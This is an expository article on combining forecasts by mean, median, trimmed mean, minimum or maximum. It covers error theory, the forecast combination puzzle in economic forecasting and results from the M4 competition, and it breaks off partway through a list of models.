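# Combining many models' forecasts by mean, median, minimum or maximum

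## What the mean, median, minimum and maximum do to a set of forecasts

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same thing into a single forecast, called the combination. Each model or person that supplies a forecast is a member. Retailers, energy companies, economists and epidemiologists all use the technique. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) found in *Forecast combinations* that nearly 14 per cent of the forecasting papers published in 2021 dealt with it. The simplest way to combine forecasts is by a fixed rule, taking the mean, median, minimum or maximum of the members' forecasts. These rules need no record of the members' past performance. They behave differently from one another both when one member fails badly and when every member is sound.

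In 1818 Laplace derived a formula for combining two estimates of the same coefficient, then judged it unusable because he did not know the distribution of the errors. In 1906 Francis Galton collected 787 guesses at the weight of an ox and found that the median was within nine pounds of the actual weight. Forecasters began combining forecasts in the 1960s. In 1963 Barnard averaged two sets of airline traffic forecasts and got a smaller error variance than either set had alone. According to Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, Bates and Granger generalised the simple average in 1969 by weighting each forecast according to its past performance. Most forecasters date the field from their paper. Twenty years later Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 works and concluded that combining improves accuracy substantially and that simple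 methods often do about as well as complicated ones. The next section, on economic forecasts, considers why weights fitted to past errors so often perform poorly.

### Kinds of forecast and how to score them

A point forecast is one number, such as inflation of 2.4 per cent next year. The usual penalty is the squared error, the square of the gap between forecast and outcome, so doubling the gap quadruples the penalty. The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors over many forecasts.

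For a yes-or-no event, the forecast is a probability, and the outcome is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always forecasts 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25.

A quantile forecast is a value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. Its standard penalty is the pinball loss, also called tick loss, which weights misses above and below unequally. For a forecast q at probability level τ, the loss is τ(y − q) if the outcome y is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below. Suppose a hospital's 90 per cent quantile for next week's admissions is 100. If 110 patients arrive, the loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9; if 90 arrive, it is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The weights differ because outcomes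 should exceed a correct 90 per cent quantile one time in ten, and with these weights the expected loss is smallest at that quantile.

Two quantile forecasts make a prediction interval, a lower and an upper bound meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside. If a forecaster's 90 per cent intervals contain only 70 per cent of outcomes, they are too narrow or in the wrong place. Coverage is one form of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 30 per cent of the days to which a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. Forecasts can be calibrated or have high coverage without being informative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30 per cent every day is calibrated, and an interval from zero to infinity contains every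 non-negative outcome. The Brier score and the pinball loss penalise uninformative forecasts as well as poor calibration.

### Four rules and one broken member

The simple mean is the equally weighted average of the members' forecasts. The median is the middle forecast when they are ordered from lowest to highest or, if the number of members is even, the average of the middle two. The minimum is the lowest forecast and the maximum is the highest. A combination that uses either the minimum or the maximum is an extreme combination.

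The trimmed mean is the average of the forecasts that remain after a fixed share of the highest and lowest is removed. Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer (2018), in *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package*, give 10 per cent from each end as the typical amount. The trimmed mean equals the simple mean when nothing is removed and the median when as much as possible is removed. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) describes one-sided versions for forecasts of financial losses, which drop only the lowest forecasts or only the highest. Dropping the lowest forecasts until only one is left gives the maximum.

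Suppose five models forecast next month's sales. Four give 10, 11, 12 and 13, and the fifth gives 100 because its input data were in the wrong units. In a second version of this error, the fifth gives −100.

| Rule | 10, 11, 12, 13 and 100 | 10, 11, 12, 13 and −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 29.2 | −10.8 |
| Median | 12 | 11 |
| Trimmed mean (one dropped at each end) | 12 | 11 |
| Minimum | 10 | −100 |
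| Maximum | 100 | 13 |

The mean lands on a value that no model forecast, sound or broken. With five models, a single failure shifts the mean by one fifth of the failure's size, and since a broken model can be wrong by any amount, the shift has no upper limit. Adding models reduces the shift. Among a hundred models, one stray forecast of 100 would move the mean by less than 1, but a stray forecast of a million would still move it by about 10,000.

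One failed forecast moves the median by at most one place in the list, however large the failure. If a second model also breaks and gives 100, the list becomes 10, 11, 12, 100, 100 and the median is still 12. A third failure in the same direction raises it to 100. The median stays within the range of the sound forecasts as long as fewer than half the models have failed. The trimmed mean in the table tolerates one failure, but two in the same direction raise it to 41.

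The minimum and maximum are each robust to failures in only one direction, where robustness means how little the combined forecast suffers when members fail badly. Four of the five models could forecast far too high and the minimum would still be 10, but a single model forecasting far too low would ruin it. The reverse is true of the maximum. An extreme therefore makes sense as a safeguard only for a user who knows which way the members fail and is sure that none of them can fail the other way.

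The median protects against a few bad forecasts, but it is less accurate than the mean when no model is broken and the errors are independent and follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve. Under those conditions, the median of a large panel has an error variance about 57 per cent higher than the mean's, because it makes less use of the forecasts away from the middle. That may be why the evidence on mean against median is so mixed. Wang and colleagues found little consensus among the studies they reviewed: one found no significant difference, another favoured the mean, and Galton preferred the median for guesses of an ox's weight. They also report that Jose and Winkler found trimmed means did well, particularly when the members' forecasts varied widely. Which rule works better in a given field presumably depends on how often members go badly wrong, and the median doesn't help if a majority of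 them go wrong together.

### Why averaging helps at all

There is an exact reason why the mean of several forecasts does well under squared error, and it needs no assumption about the models. Write f₁, …, fₙ for the forecasts, f̄ for their mean and y for the outcome. Each member's error splits into the error of the mean and the member's own distance from the mean:

fᵢ − y = (f̄ − y) + (fᵢ − f̄)

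Square both sides and average over the members. The cross-term contains the average of fᵢ − f̄, which is zero because distances from a mean cancel out. What remains, after rearranging, is

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Krogh and Vedelsby published this identity, called the ambiguity decomposition, for neural networks in 1994. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves it line by line for any weights that sum to one. The identity also applies to probability forecasts. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) write it out in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* for outcomes of 0 and 1, where the squared error is the Brier score of a single forecast.

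Since the spread cannot be negative, the squared error of the mean is never higher than the members' average squared error, and it is lower whenever the members disagree. The exact difference has another formula under other penalties, but the mean's penalty is still never higher than the members' average if the penalty is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. The pinball loss is convex, so the mean of several quantile forecasts never has a higher loss than the members have on average.

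This guarantee can hold even when the mean is much worse than most of the models. If actual sales are 12 in the earlier example, with forecasts of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 100, the members' average squared error is 1,550, nearly all of it from the broken model. Their spread around the mean of 29.2 is 1,254.16. The difference, 295.84, is the squared error of the mean. That is far below 1,550, but each of the four sound models has a squared error of 4 or less. The mean beat the average member only because the broken model made the average error so large. When disagreement comes from one wild forecast, it raises both terms of the identity together, and a user gains nothing from it.

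Averaging reduced the error in the airline forecasts behind Bates and Granger's paper. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the monthly errors for passenger miles flown in 1953, from exponential smoothing (a running average that favours recent months) and from a Box-Jenkins model (a regression of the series on its own past). The mean squared errors were 196 and 188, and the simple mean of the two forecasts had 150. The identity explains the gain, since the members' average of 191.9 minus their spread of 41.9 is 150.0.

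The monthly figures also show where that spread came from. In seven of the twelve months, both methods erred in the same direction. In November both overshot by 12, so averaging did not reduce the error. In July one overshot by 24 and the other fell short by 10, and that month accounted for more than half of the year's gain.

### The floor that shared errors set

July was useful because the two errors pointed in opposite directions. How often this happens depends on the error correlation, the degree to which members tend to be wrong in the same direction at the same time. Take n members that are all unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over time. Let each have error variance s², and let every pair have error correlation r. The error of the mean is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of the sum contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r·s², and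 dividing by n² gives

variance of the mean's error = s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

Ten members with independent errors (r = 0) have a combined variance of 0.1 s², compared with 0.55 s² when r = 0.5. Adding more members of the same kind barely helps, because the variance falls towards r·s² as n grows but never below it. At r = 0.5 that limit is 0.5 s², the same variance as two independent members would give.

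Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, shows that for members of unequal quality, the variance of the mean is 1/n times the members' average variance plus (n − 1)/n times their average covariance. With ten members, nine tenths of the weight is on the average covariance. Käso adds that in practice the correlations are mostly positive, since forecasters use similar methods on similar data. Language models are a recent example. Aitchison and colleagues found that several leading models gave such similar probabilities that adding another forecast from the same or a similar model helped only a fraction as much as adding an equally skilled but less similar one would.

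The formula also shows how quickly adding members reduces the variance. The mean of n members has a variance s²(1 − r)(n − 1)/n lower than that of a single member. The largest possible reduction is s²(1 − r), so two members achieve half of it and three achieve two thirds, whatever the correlation. This is consistent with work from 1978 cited in Clemen's review. Libby and Blashfield reported that most of the improvement came with the first two or three forecasts, and Hogarth recommended consulting between 6 and 20 forecasters, which by the formula achieves 83 to 95 per cent of the largest possible reduction.

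Errors that all the forecasts share have to be removed some other way. In the airline example, the simple mean overestimated traffic in every month from June to December. Both forecasts were too high in September and October, so no reweighting could have removed the error in those months. Liu and Vasnev added half of the combined forecast's error from the previous month to each new forecast. This reduced the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a larger improvement than combining had achieved.

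### When the mean beats the better of two

Beating the average member is guaranteed, and beating the better one is not. For two unbiased forecasts the condition is short enough to derive in full. Let the better forecast have error standard deviation s, the worse one k·s with k at least 1, and let r be their error correlation. Setting equal weights in the variance formula that Clements gives for a pair of forecasts yields

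variance of the mean's error = s²(1 + k² + 2rk)/4

This is smaller than s² exactly when

k² + 2rk < 3

Averaging two forecasts with independent errors improves on the better one as long as the worse one's error standard deviation is less than 1.73 times as large, or three times the variance. The limit drops to 1.30 when the errors have a correlation of r = 0.5. At r = 0.9 it is 1.05, so averaging reduces accuracy if one forecast is more than about 5 per cent worse than the other. Highly correlated forecasts are therefore worth averaging only if they are almost equally accurate, and even then the gain is small.

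Bates and Granger's paper has one example in which the mean beats the better forecast and one in which it doesn't. For the airline forecasts, k is about 1.02 and the error correlation about 0.56 (measured around zero, since neither method was perfectly unbiased), so k² + 2rk is about 2.2 and the mean wins. They also forecast the output of Britain's gas, electricity and water industries from 1950 to 1965, using a straight-line trend and an exponential one. In the recalculated figures that Clements prints, the squared errors add up to 263.3 for the straight line and 84.4 for the exponential. Here k is about 1.77, which is too high for the mean to win even if the errors were independent. The squared errors of the simple mean add up to about 110, clearly worse than the exponential trend alone. Giving the straight line a weight of only 0.16 reduces the sum to 78.8, but forecasters could not have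 known that weight until the sixteen years were over.

For more than two members, Käso derives a sufficient test that is stricter than necessary. Let v be the best member's error variance divided by the worst member's. If the error correlations are all positive or zero and their average is at most (n·v − 1)/(n − 1), the simple mean is at least as good as every member. Ten members whose variances lie within 20 per cent of the worst (v = 0.8) pass if their average correlation is no higher than 0.78. Käso uses this result to explain why simple means often succeed. Competing forecasts tend to be about equally good, so the mean can improve on them even when their errors are quite strongly correlated.

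### Why an extreme drifts away from the truth

A minimum or maximum can be distorted by a member that fails, but it is also biased when every member works properly. Suppose n members have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation s. The errors of the mean and median also centre on zero, but the maximum is always the forecast with the highest error, so it is too high on average.

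Each member has an 84 per cent chance of an error below +s. The chance that ten independent members all stay below that mark is 0.84^10, or about 18 per cent, so the maximum of ten good forecasts is more than one standard deviation too high in over four cases out of five. Its expected error is 1.16 s with five members, 1.54 s with ten and 1.87 s with twenty. The minimum is biased downwards by the same amount. Adding equally good models increases these biases, whereas adding models to a mean reduces its error or, at worst, leaves it unchanged.

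With ten independent members, the maximum has an expected squared error of about 2.7 s², compared with s² for any one member and 0.1 s² for the simple mean. Correlation between the members' errors reduces the maximum's bias, because a shared error moves all the forecasts together and doesn't change the gap between the highest and the rest. A correlation of r multiplies the bias by √(1 − r), which brings it down to about 1.09 s for ten members at r = 0.5.

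The same drift spoils calibration. Suppose each event has a true chance of 30 per cent, and ten models give probabilities that scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Their mean stays close to 30 per cent, but their maximum averages about 45, so a user who relies on the maximum will see events forecast at about 45 per cent happen 30 per cent of the time. Taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound of the models' intervals raises coverage by the same mechanism.

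An extreme is sometimes the better choice. If all the members share a downward bias, averaging leaves it in place and the maximum offsets it. But the size of the offset depends on the number of members, not the size of the bias. If ten independent members all run low by 1.5 s, their maximum happens to be right on average; with twenty, it would overshoot by about 0.37 s. A user may also want a high number when a shortfall, such as of hospital beds or bank capital, would do far more harm than a surplus. A quantile forecast meets that need more directly because it has a stated probability, whereas the safety margin in a maximum changes whenever someone adds a model to the panel.

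### Two meanings of "best member"

Studies often report whether a combined forecast beat the "best model", which can mean two very different things. It can mean the model that turned out most accurate over the test period, which nobody could know beforehand, or the model a user would have picked beforehand from past accuracy alone.

In the airline data, the method that forecast better in the first half of 1953 forecast worse in the second. Exponential smoothing had a mean squared error of 164 over the first six months, against 289 for the Box-Jenkins model, so a manager choosing between them on that record at the end of June would have taken exponential smoothing. Over the next six months its error rose to 228, while that of the Box-Jenkins model fell to 86. The simple mean of the two forecasts had an error of 206 in the first half, worse than exponential smoothing. In the second half its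 error was 94, slightly worse than the Box-Jenkins model but less than half that of exponential smoothing. Over the whole year the mean beat both methods, because each had one bad half. Weiss and colleagues also say that combinations can beat their best member because different models do well in different periods, but they regard the reduction of risk as the main argument for combining.

Twelve months of two forecasts prove little, but the pattern is common. *Forecast Combinations* (Timmermann, 2006) reports that empirical studies frequently find that combinations do better on average than methods that rely on the best member chosen beforehand. Part of the reason is that choosing the member with the lowest past error means taking a minimum, which has the bias of any extreme, because the lowest of many measured errors is partly luck. If ten models are equally good, and chance makes their measured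 errors vary with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the apparent winner will look about 15 per cent better than it is. With twenty models it will look about 19 per cent better. In either case it will forecast the next period no better than the others.

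## Economic growth and inflation: equal weights against fitted weights

Choosing the member with the best record puts all the weight on one forecast. Bates and Granger's method keeps every member and gives more weight to those with smaller past errors. In forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment, such fitted weights have often failed to beat the simple mean, even though the mean ignores past errors.

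### The best weights and the cost of missing them

Take two unbiased forecasts with error variances s₁² and s₂² and error covariance c. The first gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, give the value of w that makes the combined error variance as small as possible:

w* = (s₂² − c)/(s₁² + s₂² − 2c)

If the errors are uncorrelated, c is zero and each forecast's weight is proportional to the inverse of its variance. With variances of 1 and 1.5, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the combined variance is 0.36 × 1 + 0.16 × 1.5 = 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625. Even a forecaster who knew both variances exactly would therefore get a variance only 4 per cent lower than that of the simple mean.

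A weight that misses the optimum by d adds d²(s₁² + s₂² − 2c) to the variance, which is 2.5d² in this example. Equal weights miss it by 0.1 and so add 0.025, which is the most that fitting could gain over the mean. Fitted weights beat the mean only if they typically miss by less than 0.1.

Fitted weights need a fair amount of data to get that close to the optimum. If the errors are normally distributed and their variances never change, fitting one weight by least squares to T past outcomes adds v/(T − 2) to the variance on average, where v is the variance at the optimum. Setting 0.6/(T − 2) equal to 0.025 gives T = 26, so it takes six and a half years of quarterly data to match the mean. With ten members there are nine weights to fit, and the average addition becomes 9v/(T − 10). After ten years of quarterly data, that is 30 per cent of v, and equal weights are unlikely to add that much if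 the ten members are of similar quality.

Correlated errors make the weights erratic. Once the correlation exceeds s₁/s₂ (0.82 here), the formula gives the worse forecast a negative weight, because subtracting some of it removes part of their shared error. At a correlation of 0.9, the weights are 1.35 and −0.35. A weight fitted to 26 past outcomes would typically differ from the ideal weight by 0.1 if the errors were uncorrelated, but by about 0.37 at a correlation of 0.9. Economic forecasters share much of their data, so their errors tend to be strongly correlated.

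### Seven countries and a survey of forecasters

Stock and Watson (2004) named the "forecast combination puzzle" in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. They used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Each member model forecast output growth from past growth and a single predictor. A predictor that worked in one decade or country often failed in the next, and on average the members did worse than a benchmark that used only past growth. Combinations of them often beat that benchmark. The most successful combinations, including the mean, responded least to the members' recent performance.

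Estimation error alone could produce much of this result. Fitting free weights for 73 members to all 164 quarters in the 41 years would, by the formula above, add variance equal to nearly 80 per cent of v, even in an economy that never changed. But Stock and Watson were also surprised because recent performance should be at least somewhat useful if the members' relative accuracy is stable. They found the result difficult to explain with theory that assumes a stationary environment, one whose statistical properties stay the same over time.

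The same question arises when the forecasts come from people instead of models. Every quarter, the European Central Bank asks professional forecasters for forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment in the euro area. *Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) compared the simple mean of these forecasts with trimmed means, weights based on past performance, least-squares estimates of the optimal weights and several other schemes in a simulated real-time test. Only a few schemes beat the simple mean for growth and unemployment, but more did for inflation.

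But when researchers try many schemes, some will beat the mean by luck. Genre and colleagues therefore applied White's reality check, which tests whether the best candidate beats a benchmark by more than luck would explain, given how many were tried. After this correction, they warned against assuming that any of the improvements would last. The improvements also became less clear when the test period included the financial crisis.

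In *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012) were more hopeful about the same survey. They found that optimal weights for growth and inflation are workable even with many forecasters, provided that every weight is positive and the weights sum to one. Without some such restriction, the weights are hard to estimate reliably, because fifty forecasters have 1,275 error variances and covariances, and the survey, which began in 1999, adds only four rounds a year.

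### How far estimation error explains the puzzle

Smith and Wallis argued in 2009 that error in estimating the weights has a small effect but is enough to explain the puzzle. As Frazier and colleagues restate the argument, suppose the optimal weight on each of two forecasts is one half. A fitted weight will differ slightly from that, so the fitted combination's mean squared error exceeds the simple mean's by roughly the average squared difference between the two combinations. Claeskens and co-authors later treated the fitted weights as random and found that, once their variance is taken into account, supposedly optimal weights can do worse than equal ones.

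If this explanation is right, fitted weights should do worse as the number of members approaches the number of past outcomes. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) provides a clean test, using teams' competition forecasts of Walmart's daily sales, with 21 days of past forecasts from which to learn the weights. One benchmark was a regression that allowed negative or very large weights. Its root mean squared error, scaled to make products comparable, was 24 per cent above the simple mean's with 5 teams, 58 per cent with 10, 166 per cent with 15 and 554 per cent with 20, when it had almost as many weights as days. With 50 teams the gap fell to 115 per cent. Methods that estimated much less from the same 21 days did better. Weighting each of 15 teams by its inverse error variance beat the mean by 1 per cent, and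 adding a single correlation, common to every pair of teams, raised the gain to 2.3 per cent.

Equal weights can also do better in simulations. Zhao (2015), in *The Robustness of Forecast Combination in Unstable Environments*, simulated the errors of forecasters whose accuracy was known. With 30 equally accurate forecasters, a family of algorithms that revise the weights after each outcome could have a mean squared error 5 to 10 times that of the simple mean. Those algorithms kept giving more weight to forecasters that had only been lucky. Zhao suggests sorting forecasters into a few groups of similar accuracy, averaging within each group and fitting weights only to the group averages.

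Estimation error is a less convincing explanation for the success of equal weights when there are only two or three models and a long record. The error added by fitting one weight shrinks quickly as the record grows, as the 26 quarters in the example indicate. A forecaster with 60 quarters should get more accurate forecasts from a fitted weight than from equal weights if the errors keep behaving as they did.

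### Improving on the best member or merely matching it

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two aims of combining forecasts. One is to beat every member, which a good combination can do when the members hold different information. The other is to match the best member without knowing beforehand which one it is, and this is the most a combination can do when that member is already about as good as a forecast can be.

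They illustrate each with a small example. In one, the outcome depends on the sum of two variables and each member sees only one of them, so both contribute something. In the other, the outcome depends on a single variable, which one member uses while the other forecasts the historical average, so the right weights are 1 and 0. The simple mean's squared error is then the unavoidable error variance plus a quarter of the variance that the good member can predict. If half the variation in the outcome is predictable, that is 25 per cent higher than the good member's squared error, however much data accumulates.

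The two aims also differ in how much error they add. With K members and T past outcomes, searching for the best combination unavoidably adds error of the order of K·log(1 + T/K)/T when T is larger than K². Matching the best member adds error of the order of log(K)/T. With 5 members and 100 outcomes, these come to 0.15 and 0.016. The constants in front are unknown, so the ratio of nine or ten is only a rough guide, but searching for the best combination clearly adds a lot of error, with no benefit if no combination can improve on the best member.

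This refines the estimation-error account more than it competes with it, because the two aims differ in how many things must be estimated. But it weakens the simple mean's reputation for robustness. Qian and colleagues point out that researchers usually screen their models before combining them, and professional forecasters presumably discard their own worst attempts, so the published comparisons include few very bad forecasts. They add that people tend not to emphasize the mean's poor results. A single poor or redundant forecast can substantially change the mean's accuracy. They propose treating the simple mean as one more candidate and using an adaptive method to weigh it against the alternatives.

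### Tests too weak to find a winner

Frazier and colleagues question whether the usual comparisons could detect better weights. They simulated a series in which each value depends on the two before it. One model forecast from the latest value, and the other from the value before that. They used half of each sample to fit the models and weights, and the other half to test whether the fitted combination was more accurate than the equally weighted one. When the optimal weight was 0.25, well away from the equal weight of 0.5, fewer than half of the tests favoured the fitted weights at every sample size below 1,000 observations, which is 250 years of quarterly data.

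The problem arises because researchers usually fit the models first and the weights afterwards, so the test statistic doesn't follow the normal distribution they assume. Fitting the models and weights together removes the problem, and with daily returns on the S&P 500 share index the puzzle disappears. Users of a survey can't do this because they see only the forecasts, not the models behind them.

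Weak tests explain why so many studies report no significant difference between equal and fitted weights, but not why the mean should do better, since noise alone would favour neither. Estimation error does explain the mean's advantage. Fitting the weights loses about as much accuracy as it gains, and short samples make any remaining difference hard to detect. Because the tests are weak, a long run of insignificant differences is also poor evidence that equal weights are as good as any.

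### Structural breaks and pooling as insurance

All of this assumes that past errors are a fair guide to future ones, but in economics they often aren't. A structural break is a lasting change in the process being forecast, such as a shift in the average level of inflation. Hendry and Clements (2002) argue in *Pooling of Forecasts* that breaks are a main reason why combining works and why equal weights can beat fitted ones. If each model leaves out something important, a break in one variable makes some models less accurate, and a later break in another variable does the same to others. Fitted weights may favour a model only because the variables it relies on have not yet had a break, and the combined forecast then suffers most when they do.

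The earlier pair of forecasts illustrates how much protection equal weights can give against a break. Suppose a break raises the error variance of the better forecast from 1 to 4. The old weights of 0.6 and 0.4 now give a combined variance of 1.68, against 1.375 for equal weights. If the break instead raises the other forecast's variance from 1.5 to 4, the old weights give 1.00 and equal weights 1.25. If the two breaks are equally likely, the average variance is 1.34 for the old weights and 1.31 for equal weights. Equal weights therefore have a slightly lower average variance and avoid the worst result, although their variance was slightly higher before the break.

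Hendry and Clements ran simulations that separate the effect of breaks from that of estimation error. With two members and no break, fitted weights beat the mean. Their mean squared error was 0.24, against 0.27 for the mean, with 100 past observations, and 0.32 against 0.33 with only 10. They then used 20 observations and shifted the average of one explanatory variable just before the forecast. The mean now did better, with an error of 0.31 against 0.34 for fitted weights after a shift of one standard deviation, and 0.37 against 0.52 after a shift of two.

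So a break can reverse the ranking where estimation error could not, but it doesn't always. When the exercise was repeated with other variances and correlations, the fitted weights still did better in six of the ten experiments with a single shift. The outcome depended on whether the shift pushed the two forecasts in opposite directions, and by how much. The results support pooling as insurance but don't establish a general rule in favour of equal weights.

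Averaging provides no insurance when every model misses the same break. If the change affects the forecast variable itself after the forecasts are out, all the models usually err in the same direction, and Hendry and Clements say that averaging neither solves the problem nor makes it worse. If both forecasts in the example overshoot by 3, the squared error of each combination rises by 9, to 9.6 for the optimal weights and 9.625 for equal weights.

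After a break, a pool benefits from members that recover at different speeds. Many economic models pull their forecasts back towards a long-run relationship, so they keep failing for many periods if that relationship has moved. A crude method that extrapolates from the latest change adapts sooner. Before the break, a statistical test might have shown that the crude method added nothing to the better model, and a careful forecaster would have dropped it. For this reason, Hendry and Clements reject the rule that a pool should contain only members that pass such a test.

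They also reworked Bates and Granger's figures for Britain's gas, electricity and water output. In the 1960s the straight-line trend forecast far too little and the exponential trend on average forecast too much, so their biases offset each other in a mixture. Correcting each forecast by its own average past error removed the benefit of mixing. The corrected exponential trend had a sum of squared errors of 77.0, compared with 78.8 for the mixture of the original forecasts that was best in hindsight, and no mixture of the two corrected forecasts did better than 77.0. Forecasting from year-to-year changes (differencing) lowered the exponential trend's total to 59.0. Like Liu and Vasnev's correction of the airline forecasts, this fixed a fault that weights could only offset.

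### Where fitted weights have won

Two studies from 2026 find that fitted weights can beat the mean if they are constrained. Su and colleagues applied their method to the United States Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2000 to mid-2025. The method starts with weights based on past accuracy, then reduces the weight of forecasters whose current forecasts are far from the group average. A penalty term limits how far the final weights move from the starting ones, and Su and colleagues set its strength using the preceding 16 quarters. All weights are positive and sum to one.

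Averaged over forecasts for the current and next quarter, the method's scaled root mean squared error was lower than the simple mean's by 4.1 per cent for nominal GDP growth, 5.7 per cent for the change in unemployment and 2.5 per cent for inflation. Three methods that relied on past accuracy alone were less accurate than the mean in eight of nine comparisons. The authors suspect that this is because forecasters keep joining and leaving the survey, which makes their records a poor guide. Trimming the highest and lowest tenth of the forecasts improved on the mean by less than 1 per cent, so extreme individual forecasts were evidently not the main problem. The puzzle partly remains, because the winning forecast is itself a simple mean of six versions of the method.

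This kind of restraint, which statisticians call regularisation, pulls the weights towards values based on past accuracy, and towards equality only when there are no records to use. Other methods shrink the weights towards equality. One of these, developed by Sancetta and tested by Zhao, raises any weight below half of an equal share to that level and scales down the rest. It performed better than the methods it was compared with when individual forecasters suddenly became more or less accurate. In a stable setting with one clearly superior forecaster, the same floor would make the combined forecast less accurate by limiting that forecaster's weight.

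The other study used far more data than economists have. Fracarolli and Riezler (2026, *Which Model, For Which Variable?*) forecast the condition of intensive-care patients over the next 24 hours, using five hospital databases and 14 models. Their 94 variables include heart rate, laboratory results and drug doses. They fitted a separate set of weights for each variable. They then compared every combination with the best member chosen beforehand, which was the model with the lowest error on separate validation data. The results below are averages over the five databases.

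| Combination | Change in mean squared error against the best member chosen beforehand |
|---|---|
| Simple mean of the five best models overall | −4.9% |
| Fitted weights, free to be negative | −4.9% |
| Simple mean of the five best models for each variable | −7.0% |
| Weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on by rank for each variable, scaled to sum to one | −7.9% |
| Fitted weights, positive and summing to one | −8.7% |

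Fracarolli and Riezler conclude that the puzzle "does not reproduce here". They attribute this to the amount of data behind each weight, which the estimation-error account would predict. The smallest database yielded 97,061 windows of patient data, though many of them overlap. When they fitted the weights on only half of the validation data, the gain in that database ranged from 1.2 to 11.2 per cent depending on which half they used. In one database, the unrestricted weights were 1.8 per cent worse than the single model.

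Choosing five models separately for each variable and averaging them equally achieved four fifths of the gain without fitted weights. The full fitting procedure improved on the simple ranking rule by 0.8 percentage points. The data were mainly useful for showing which models to include for each variable. This selection still relies on past accuracy, so the result is evidence against a simple mean of all available models, but little evidence against equal weights for a few well-chosen ones.

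The equally weighted mean did worse when the pool also included two standard statistical methods and a much stronger member, a gradient-boosted tree (a model that adds up many small decision trees). The mean had a higher error than the tree in four of the five databases. Fitted weights still beat the tree by 2.9 to 5.9 per cent, although in one database the difference could have been chance. The original models' errors had an average correlation of between 0.82 and 0.87, so averaging them cancelled little error, and the equally weighted mean had little chance of beating a clearly better member.

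## The M4 competition: combinations against the best single method

Studies of growth and inflation cover a few outcomes over a few decades, so a single crisis can change which method looks best. The M4 competition of 2018 instead tested forecasting methods on 100,000 time series. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations.

### The series, the scores and the benchmark

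M4 was the fourth of the forecasting competitions that Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. It ran from January to May 2018, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. The organisers drew the time series at random from a database of 900,000, most of them economic, financial, demographic or industrial. They removed the names and dates and held back the latest observations. Entrants had to forecast these, six years ahead for yearly series, 18 months for monthly ones and 48 hours for hourly ones. There were 48,000 monthly, 24,000 quarterly and 23,000 yearly series but only 5,000 weekly, daily and hourly ones in total, so the first three kinds largely decided the overall ranking.

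The organisers needed measures that did not depend on a series' units, and they used two. The first, sMAPE, expresses the absolute error as a percentage of the average of forecast and outcome:

sMAPE = average of 200 × |y − f| / (|y| + |f|)

The second, MASE, divides the average absolute error by the average absolute change in the past data between the same season in consecutive cycles, such as from one January to the next. The final score, OWA, divides a method's sMAPE and MASE by those of a naive forecast, which repeats the last value adjusted for the season, and averages the two ratios. The naive forecast therefore scores 1, and lower is better.

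Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, point out that sMAPE favours forecasts that are too high. If the outcome is 100, the sMAPE is 40 per cent for a forecast of 150 and 67 per cent for a forecast of 50.

The benchmark, Comb, was the simple mean of the forecasts from three kinds of exponential smoothing: one without a trend, one with a trend and one with a trend that gradually flattens out. Only 17 methods beat it.

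The table gives the main scores, most of them from *N-BEATS* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019). The scores for Comb and the sixth-placed entry are derived from percentage gains over Comb. *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020) lists these gains for the top ten.

| Entry | Rank | sMAPE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of a neural network and exponential smoothing | 1 | 11.37 | 0.821 |
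| Nine methods with weights learned for each series | 2 | 11.72 | 0.838 |
| Median of four standard models | 6 | 11.89 | 0.848 |
| Best single statistical method | 8 | 11.99 | 0.861 |
| Comb | benchmark | 12.55 | 0.898 |
| Best pure machine-learning method | 23 | 12.89 | 0.915 |

Comb was hard to beat, but the best single method had an OWA 4 per cent lower. That method was picked from dozens of entries after the results were known. Even so, several combinations did better.

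The count of 12 out of 17 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how many entrants combined forecasts, and the teams that did may also have had better models. The categories also overlap. The organisers classed the winner, by Smyl of Uber, as a hybrid, but Oreshkin and colleagues note that all the top entries averaged several models. A better test compares a combination with the individual models in it.

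### The median of four standard models

Petropoulos and Svetunkov (2020), in *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models*, made that comparison for their own entry. They fitted four models to each series, using existing software with its default settings:

- Exponential smoothing. The software considers up to 15 variants, or 30 for weekly and hourly data, and keeps the one that fits best after a penalty for extra parameters.
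- Complex exponential smoothing, which can follow non-linear trends without a prior choice between a model with a trend and one without.
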